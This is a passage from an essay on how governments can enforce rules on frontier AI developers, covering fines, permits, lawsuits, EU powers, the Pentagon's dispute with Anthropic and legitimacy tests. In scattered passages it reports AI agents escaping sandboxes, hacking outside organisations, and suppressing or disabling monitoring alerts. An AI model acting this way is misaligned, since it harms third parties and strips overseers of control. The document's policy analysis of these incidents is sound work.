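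Braithwaite replied in *The Essence of Responsive Regulation* (2011) that starting at the bottom is a presumption, which officials should override when the context requires it. A regulator facing an immediate risk to life should begin near the top. He also suggested that weak regulators could recruit others to apply pressure, such as insurers, business customers and professional bodies. These replies make the theory easier to defend but less definite. Officials who may start at any level need another rule for choosing one, and for frontier AI the sensible rule is to consider how much harm could occur before they can next act.

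### The rungs that exist for frontier developers

California can fine AI developers, but the fines are small. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue. The penalty covers missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and departures from the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the act gives the state no way to fine a smaller one that fails to report.

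Legislators in California and New York lowered the maximum fines they had first proposed. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The vetoed SB 1047 set fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $200 million in computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. New York's act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and amendments cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

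The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a smaller penalty. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can, after a hearing, charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns it. The office can also make rules, including on what developers must publish after an incident, which lets the state strengthen its milder enforcement measures without a new statute. Citizens cannot sue under the act.

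The EU has most of a pyramid. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets them out as a sequence:

1. The AI Office can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
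3. The Commission can require a developer to obey the law or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

Before the last two steps, officials can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. A European developer that broke a binding promise could face a fine. American officials have no equivalent for AI, and the promises in the White House accord are not legally binding.

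*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so for negligent as well as deliberate breaches, and when a company refuses to provide documents or access. It must first share its findings with the company and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other parts of the AI Act, the caps are 7 percent or €35 million for banned practices and 3 percent or €15 million for breaches of the duties on high-risk uses. Colorado's original act, which never took effect, would have allowed fines of up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer law.

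The US federal government has no fine aimed at frontier developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can investigate a company and order it to change its conduct, but generally cannot fine it for a first offence. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball relayed reports in October that an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

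| Rung | California | New York, from 2027 | EU | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Attorney general's subpoena | Attorney general, under general law | AI Office | FTC |
| Test the model | By agreement only | By agreement only | AI Office | By agreement only |
| Fine | $1 million a violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | None for a first offence, in most cases |
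| Order safety measures | Through a court | Through a court | Commission | FTC order or a court |
| Stop a model | Through a court | Through a court | Restrict, withdraw or recall | No specific power |
| Suspend a licence | No licence exists | No licence exists | No licence exists | No licence exists |

Criminal law is a weak sanction everywhere. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told the public broadcaster KQED (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that officials would probably have treated the July intrusion as a crime if a foreign state had ordered it. But the federal hacking statute punishes people who act intentionally, and OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack anyone.

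### Fines beside revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. If OpenAI earned half of that, it took in about $95,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum fine would equal ten and a half minutes of its revenue, and New York's highest fine about half an hour. In the payoff model, fines this small remain ineffective however many later encounters there are.

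Three percent of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue, which a board would notice. But the EU bases its cap on revenue from the previous financial year, and OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion. A fine decided in late 2026 could reach only about $390 million, less than three days of revenue at the July rate. When a company grows this fast, a cap based on last year's revenue has lost most of its force by the time regulators apply it. Legislators could use the annualised revenue of the latest quarter instead.

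Fines also have indirect effects. A finding that a company lied can frighten customers and investors, and it gives the directors a reason to ask questions. These effects may be larger than the effect of the payment itself, though regulators cannot set their size.

### What Cruise lost with its permits

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

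Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said they showed only the video up to the first stop, and that it did not get the full recording until ten days later. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry paying passengers.

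Cruise could still test with a human behind the wheel. Within two days it stopped driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned. A law firm that Cruise hired found no intention to deceive, and reported that a bad internet connection had interrupted the video. The firm also blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

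The permit suspensions affected Cruise far more than the later fines, which came to about $2.1 million from the utilities commission, the federal road safety agency and a criminal case over a false report. General Motors gave up on the business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

Because Cruise needed permission to operate, the department did not have to prove its case in court first. It acted 22 days after the crash, and Cruise then had to show that it was safe. Officials could also stop the riskiest activity and let the rest continue. Waymo, a competitor with its own permits, kept running driverless taxis in the city, so the public did not lose the technology when Cruise mishandled the incident.

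Cruise's collapse can also support the case against licences. A human driver caused the first collision, and a sanction that ends in the loss of a company may exceed what the breach deserved. The department had meant the suspension to be temporary, and General Motors' doubts about the cost partly explain the outcome. A regulator can control how long a suspension lasts but not how investors react to it. A developer with one main model would face the same risk.

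### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced it the next day. That same day, as Duball reported, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models.

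On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring the public needed. Holtzclaw's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the breach "entirely foreseeable".

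The case rests on two old and general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists what the state wants:

- orders to stop the practices and remove the danger;
- $2,500 for each violation by each defendant;
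- the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly;
- the surrender of profits from the violations.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had told the public about only 27. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the judge counted each misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

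The nuisance claim could matter more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Santa Clara County used this law in an unexpected way in 2000, when it sued makers of lead paint. Other local governments joined, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. So the theory can succeed, but a case can take 19 years, which is 38 generations of models at one every six months. A judge can grant a temporary order much sooner if the state shows that the danger is continuing.

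OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions, and promised to keep working with the attorney general's office.

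The reply has some force. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, and California had not sued Anthropic. If OpenAI had been candid since July, an enforceable agreement would fit the pyramid better than a lawsuit. The state says the company was not candid, because it gave investigators a count three times as high as the public one and gave thin answers to subpoenas. If that is true, the state's escalation followed the theory closely, moving from asking to compelling to suing in less than three months.

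According to Boone, Bonta's complaint relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and on a research report OpenAI published a month later about how hard capable models are to supervise. This creates a problem for later cases, because other developers will see that published safety research can become evidence. The state could reduce this problem by using such reports to prove what a company knew, without treating their publication as an admission of fault.

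### The EU's first investigation

The AI Office began with its mildest measure, formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. On 11 September a Commission spokesman raised the most severe measure, saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, "EU threatens AI providers with model recall").

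By mid-October the office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents. This dispute affects the recall power as much as the reporting duty. The Commission cannot recall the internal model behind most of the July breach, because it was never on the market. The EU's strongest enforcement power may therefore not cover the models that pose the newest risks.

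Limited capacity also weakens enforcement. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A company that knows the office cannot run several evaluations at once will take its threats less seriously, just as managers in the payoff model take a suspension less seriously when they rarely see one.

### Power to block a release or order a shutdown

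American legislators are now considering the toughest sanctions, which have been missing. The Senate draft described earlier would let the government block an unsafe model, and in November California's agencies recommended an emergency shutdown power. Stan reported that senators had not settled how much power the government would hold, and that Klobuchar wanted any deal to require developers to work with government experts on testing models.

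Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for public orders. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Each company has a reason to keep going if its rivals do, but a public order can hold all of them to the same limit.

Blocking a release and ordering a shutdown cause different harms. Before release, a delay harms the developer and the customers who would have benefited, but nobody yet depends on the model. After release, hospitals and businesses may have built their work around it, and a sudden shutdown could cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent. Officials would hesitate to order one, and developers would know that, so the power to block a release is more credible. Officials who can order a shutdown also need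 milder options, such as barring one kind of test, cutting agents off from the internet or limiting a dangerous ability to approved users.

Neither power covers every danger. Blocking a release does nothing about a model already in use inside the company, so the order should also apply to internal use and testing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone may have a copy and no order can recall every copy, so officials can act only before publication.

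The most serious objection is that companies will report less if a report can lead to a shutdown. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $300 million, and its managers see a 20 percent chance that a report will bring one. Reporting then has an expected cost of $60 million. If they stay silent, they see a 10 percent chance that the state finds out and fines them $1 million, an expected cost of $100,000. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would make reporting cheaper than silence under SB 53. For reporting to be cheaper in this example, the fine for concealment would have to exceed $600 million, or $120 million if the chance of discovery rose to one half.

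Real managers also weigh their reputation, their conscience and the chance that an employee will talk. Evidence from American environmental law suggests that strong enforcement and reporting can go together. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a federal programme that reduced penalties for factories that reported their own violations. Factories were more likely to come forward if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Companies already in contact with inspectors may simply have known more about the programme, but the result fits the payoff model, because concealment looks riskier to a company that expects another inspection.

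Employees are the other check on concealment, but their legal protection has a gap. Duball relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact for the outside researchers who studied the July breach. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not mention outside evaluators, so an employee who tells one about a hidden incident has to rely on other laws. If legislators make outside verification mandatory, they could also protect employees who report to certified verifiers.

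The law can also separate stopping a danger from punishing a company. Under a safe harbour, a developer that promptly reported an incident would avoid the fine but would still face a halt if the danger continued. A developer that hid the incident would face both the halt and a penalty tied to revenue. Managers would still dislike the halt, but they could no longer avoid the larger loss by staying silent.

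Officials could misuse a shutdown power to punish a company that had offended the government. Legislators can require written reasons, limit the first order to about two weeks, and make the agency persuade a judge before extending it. The judge would need technical advice from someone independent of both sides, since the developer would otherwise know far more about the model than anyone else in the courtroom.

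## Keeping fast-changing law legitimate

Officials who can halt an AI model within days can also halt the wrong one, or halt the right one for a bad reason. Companies and citizens whose rules changed last month need a reason to obey that does not depend on liking the new rules. Lawful authority, fair procedure and democratic consent can each provide such a reason, and these six tests turn them into questions a reader can ask about an actual regime.

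| Test | What to ask | What speed puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which law lets this body make this rule? | Officials act first and look for the power afterwards |
| Notice and stability | Could people know the rule before it applied, and will it last long enough to plan by? | Rules reach back to past conduct, or change before anyone has complied |
| Reasons | Did officials publish their evidence and the alternatives they rejected? | Staff write reasons to fit a decision already made |
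| Contest | Can those affected answer to someone able to change the outcome? | The hearing comes after the damage, before the same official |
| Participation | Who outside government and the industry had a say? | Only groups with full-time staff can respond in time |
| Review | On what date must someone defend the rule again? | The emergency version becomes permanent |

### Fuller and rules that keep moving

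The test of notice and stability comes from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he told the story of a king named Rex who fails to make law in eight ways, one of which is changing the rules so often that nobody can act on them. Fuller drew eight principles from these failures: rules should be general, published, prospective, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should apply them as announced. He thought a government that wholly abandoned any one of these principles had no legal system. Short of that, he expected lawmakers to trade the principles off against each other.

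H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's main opponent, replied that these were principles of effective rule-making and had little to do with morality, since even poisoning has principles of good technique. He was right that a wicked government could satisfy all eight. A frontier AI rule can also satisfy them and still be a bad rule, but if it doesn't, a developer that wants to obey may be unable to.

Fast-changing AI law puts the most strain on constancy, the principle that laws should not change too often. How often a rule can fairly change depends on how long people need to comply with it. The California bill that would cap computing power for self-improvement would have officials adjust the caps every quarter, so a four-month training run would face at least one change before it finished. Legislators could let each run finish under the limits in force when it began, unless officials issue an emergency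 order to stop it. Companies need less protection from new reporting categories, because they can start filing a longer form almost at once.

### Does fair procedure make people comply?

The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case that fair treatment leads people to obey the law in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of getting caught. Whether they saw the police and courts as legitimate depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

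These were people's own accounts of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Experiments have given mixed results since.

- **Queensland.** Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations. At half of them, officers followed a script that explained the test, invited questions and thanked the driver, which took a little over a minute longer. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police, but only about 13 percent of drivers returned the survey.
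- **Scotland.** Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar script a few years later and found that trust in the police fell slightly. They later blamed the way managers had imposed the trial on officers.
- **Three American cities.** David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) gave some officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to randomly chosen crime hot spots. Recorded crime was 14 percent lower there than at hot spots with untrained officers, yet residents did not rate the police as more legitimate.

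The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed this literature in 2017 and concluded that nobody had shown that changing how officials treat people changes how much people obey. Tyler replied that this conclusion was premature. The American trial came later and supports part of each position, because behaviour improved without the change in belief that, in Tyler's theory, causes such improvement.

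Evidence from regulation is thinner. Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 Australians whom the tax office had accused of avoiding tax. Those who felt unfairly treated were more likely to doubt the office's legitimacy and to report resisting it, though a single survey cannot show whether the sense of unfairness came first. Nobody has studied frontier developers, whose lawyers weigh rules with less emotion than a driver at a checkpoint does. Goodwill may still matter more for these developers than for most companies, because the fines they face in California are small relative to their revenue.

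In a 1990 laboratory experiment relevant to emergency rules, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards a target set by an experimenter. Some students gave their opinion before he set it, some afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some not at all. Those who spoke afterwards found the procedure less fair than those who spoke before, but fairer than those who never spoke. A late hearing therefore has some value. But officials could also use empty hearings to win some acceptance, so it matters how often a regime's hearings have changed anything.

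### How Britain came to license embryo research

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. The same technique let scientists study human embryos in a dish. Many people thought this research was wrong, and no law addressed it. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and a social worker.

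The Warnock report of July 1984 proposed a licensing authority, backed by criminal law, and a ban on keeping any embryo alive for research beyond 14 days after fertilisation. The first trace of the body's axis appears at about day 15. Warnock accepted that people could argue for other limits, but the committee held that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". Three members dissented and opposed all research on embryos.

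Parliament nearly banned embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have prohibited it, and opponents stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary licensing authority, with lay members, to inspect laboratories until there was a law. When the government introduced its own bill, it gave MPs a free vote between a clause banning research and one allowing it up to 14 days. They chose to allow it by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, and the new statutory authority began issuing licences the following August. The law requires most of the authority's members to come from outside medicine and embryo science.

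Later decisions went much faster. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, applied to edit genes in human embryos with CRISPR, a technique that did not exist in 1990. The authority approved her application by 1 February 2016 without needing Parliament to act. Larger changes went back to elected members, who could approve them by regulation without reopening the whole act. Parliament did this in 2001 to widen the permitted purposes of research, and in 2015 to allow treatments that use a third person's mitochondria, which the Commons approved by 382 votes to 128. Parliament passed a full amending act only once, in 2008.

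Judges also had to deal with a gap in the 1990 Act, which defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation. After the cloning of Dolly the sheep, scientists could make embryos without fertilisation. In November 2001 a campaign group won a court ruling that cloned embryos fell outside the act, and within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo created outside the body. The judges interpreted the act according to its purpose, as Nonet and Selznick's responsive judge would.

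The example is encouraging for AI mainly because most of the time passed after the committee had reported. The committee took 24 of the 100 months between its appointment and the act, and ministers and Parliament took the other 76. If a new generation of AI models arrives every six months, 76 months covers more than 12 generations. People who still reject embryo research have been able to make their case through free votes, a public inquiry and the courts, which is as much as fair procedure can offer the losing side.

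British scientists also had an easier problem. Until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory much beyond a week, so the 14-day limit barely restricted their research for a quarter of a century. A cap on self-improving AI would immediately restrict the companies it covered. Britain's division of labour is easier to copy than those calm conditions. Legislators decided the moral question and set the outer limit, a body with a lay majority decided individual cases, and regulations that needed a vote covered matters in between.

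### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Although the dispute is about buying AI rather than regulating it, it is the fullest public test so far of how American officials and courts behave when the government acts quickly against a frontier AI developer.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth told Anthropic's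 chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February to accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to force it to provide its services without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

On the 27th, President Trump posted on social media directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The next working day, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, gave the department's written reasons in a four-page memorandum. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on the 4th.

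The government had a serious argument. A software supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful operations gives its unelected managers a kind of veto over armed forces commanded by an elected president. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. An early analysis in Lawfare, a website on national security law, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" but argued that the designation went beyond the statute.

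Anthropic answered that it had stated its limits openly, that it thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing, and that it had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation in question. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new version before deploying it. The government did not rebut this, and by the summer its lawyers had retreated to arguing that a future version might contain hidden changes.

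### Two courts, two statutes

The department had sent two letters, each under a different law, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. One law, a 2010 statute, covers the military's most sensitive systems, and companies challenge its use in district court. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers all federal purchasing, and Congress sent challenges under it directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

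Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled on the whole case on 27 August. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). It upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail.

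| Issue | Judge Lin, 2010 law | D.C. Circuit majority, 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law targets | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No. The law is about covert acts, not open contract terms | Yes. Motive does not matter |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, as officials had shown no urgency | Harmless, and the need for speed excused it |
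| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticising them | The department acted on the refused term, not on Anthropic's views |
| Outcome | She set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts reached opposite conclusions about notice and speech after considering the same few days of events.

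The disagreement over notice matters most for anyone who designs emergency powers. The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth turned it down on 3 June. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had already tried and failed to change his mind, it had lost nothing by not being heard earlier. Lin refused to assume that. She thought the main fear in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, rested on a misunderstanding the company could have cleared up in advance. She also relied on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August, which held that the government should have notified Hesai, a Chinese company, before listing it as a military company.

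Lin has the better argument. An official who has publicly called his decision final is a poor judge of an appeal against it. If his refusal to reconsider proves that earlier notice would have been useless, the duty to give notice has almost no force. The government also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so the matter was less urgent than it claimed. Still, a department that expects to use a supplier in a war may reasonably want to avoid becoming more dependent on it while the dispute continues.

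Her finding that the reasons were a pretext is strong but not conclusive. She thought it inconsistent to threaten to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and then call it a danger. A supplier can be both, as when a country depends on a rival for fuel. If the stated reasons were sincere, it is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

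Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

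Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, since it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin's ruling also remains in effect (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Curi described a split within the administration in September (*Top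 Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

### Repressive or autonomous law?

The events of 27 February look like repressive law. Officials announced the penalty first and assembled the legal grounds over the following days. They treated criticism as disloyalty, with Hegseth promising a move to a "more patriotic" service and Trump threatening civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the changeover. The government's own lawyers conceded that the ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors had no statutory basis, and they asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic, so companies were obeying a rule that did not legally exist. Officials broke Fuller's last principle, that they should apply the rules they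 announce and no others.

Autonomous law then worked as it ordinarily does. Judge Lin froze the measures within about a month, and the government complied for more than five months while it argued against her. It had to file its reasons in public, so anyone can now read how thin they were. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, dismissed some agencies from the case, and left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats that last point as the centre of the ruling. The point also answers the government's best argument, because elected officials can choose another supplier without branding Anthropic an enemy.

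The D.C. Circuit's ruling is also autonomous law, even though the government won. Three judges read a statute, gave reasons and disagreed in public. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* noted that Trump had appointed both judges who later formed the majority, and that Joe Biden had appointed Lin. But the dissenter, Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, so party alone does not explain the split. The majority's reading is dangerous mainly for later cases. If any supplier that shapes its own product counts as a risk whatever its motives, the rule hardly restrains the official who applies it, and procedure protects very little.

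The dispute also tests the broader claim in Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI is slipping outside law altogether, because a system without legal personality cannot be guilty of anything and does not respond to sanctions. He may be right about the systems, but the fight over Claude was between a company and a department, both subject to court orders, and so far every important decision about frontier AI has had someone like that behind it. Veitch also repeats a narrower warning from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that governments buying AI for security and surveillance have their own reasons to keep the public from seeing how it works. That warning fits the case better, since the public learned how Claude Gov is tested only because Anthropic sued.

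### Accords and executive orders

Frontier AI policy in Washington now relies largely on voluntary accords and presidential orders. The case for accords is reasonable. Companies can agree to outside auditors in weeks, officials can learn what works before writing it into law, and nobody has to litigate a voluntary promise. Britain used a voluntary licensing authority in this way for embryo research between 1985 and 1991.

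That authority published its decisions and included lay members, and everyone knew that a statute would replace it. The White House accord has none of these advantages. Without them, it leaves out everyone who did not sign, including the public, and gives companies no order they can challenge in court. It is also unclear how voluntary such promises are. Anthropic agreed to appoint auditors while the government still designated it a security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. Other companies can infer that they too risk punishment if they refuse the White House's next request.

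Executive orders have better democratic credentials, since a president answers to the whole country, but their legal authority is often doubtful. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court struck the order down 55 days later because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Most AI orders fall between the two, where the president's authority is uncertain.

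Executive orders are also easy to undo, which makes them a poor substitute for statutes. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before officials had finished the permanent reporting rule. A company that had built a compliance team for the order would have wasted that money.

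### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress has clear authority to override state AI laws, and the democratic argument for doing so is stronger than its opponents usually admit. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a California cap on computing power would also limit the models available to people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislature. Differences between states' definitions and deadlines also burden small developers more than large ones.

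The case against overriding state AI laws is that the states have passed the only binding American laws aimed at frontier developers, so an override that came before federal duties would leave a gap. The Senate rejected one hurried attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal funding. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, so it left the matter to the courts, where states can at least defend their laws.

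Car pollution law offers a middle course. Since 1967, Congress has let California set stricter emission standards than the federal ones, with federal permission, and other states may copy them, so manufacturers face at most two standards. A federal minimum for AI plus one permitted stricter version would address much of the industry's complaint about fifty different sets of state rules. The arrangement is not secure, since Congress cancelled three of California's permissions in 2025, though it did so by a recorded vote.

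### What the public wants

Americans broadly want AI held back. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of US adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said it was too slow. The next month, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. It included a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

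People can worry about AI without supporting a particular rule. The question that came closest to measuring such support was in an earlier survey, conducted in 2025 by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. In it, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Late that year, a YouGov survey found that voters opposed federal preemption by about three to one, but its sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, was campaigning against preemption.

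Respondents give up nothing by answering a poll, and few could say what a safety framework contains. The polls give legislators good reason to act but little guidance on how, so a governor or president who cites them to justify a particular emergency power is claiming more consent than voters have given. The polls do undercut the claim that the public would resent being slowed down. Legislators who want a more informed answer could follow Warnock's example and ask a mixed group of citizens and experts to spend some months on a specific question, such as whether companies may let AI systems design their successors.

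### Which safeguards cost time

These are rough estimates for an agency with its staff and forms ready, using California's existing procedures where there are any.

| Safeguard | Time it adds before an urgent rule can bind |
|---|---|
| An expiry date | None |
| Naming the statute relied on | Hours |
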